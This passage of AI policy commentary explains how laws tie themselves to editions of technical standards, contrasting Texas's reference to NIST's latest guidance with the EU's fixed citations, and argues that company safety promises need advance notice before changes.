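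Version rules settle which edition of a technical document has legal force. The Texas AI law of 2025 refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI, so changes to the guidance, good or bad, take effect without a vote in Texas. In July 2025 the White House called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change from its main AI framework, which showed that politics can affect such documents. The EU gives legal effect only to the edition of a standard that the Commission has cited. That protects companies and the public from sudden changes, but an old edition can remain in force after experts have stopped trusting it.

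All four devices make rules easier to change, which doesn't help with promises that companies already change at will. Those promises need a notice period before any change, like the one MCP's maintainers give before they remove a feature. SB 53 requires companies to disclose a change only after they make it.
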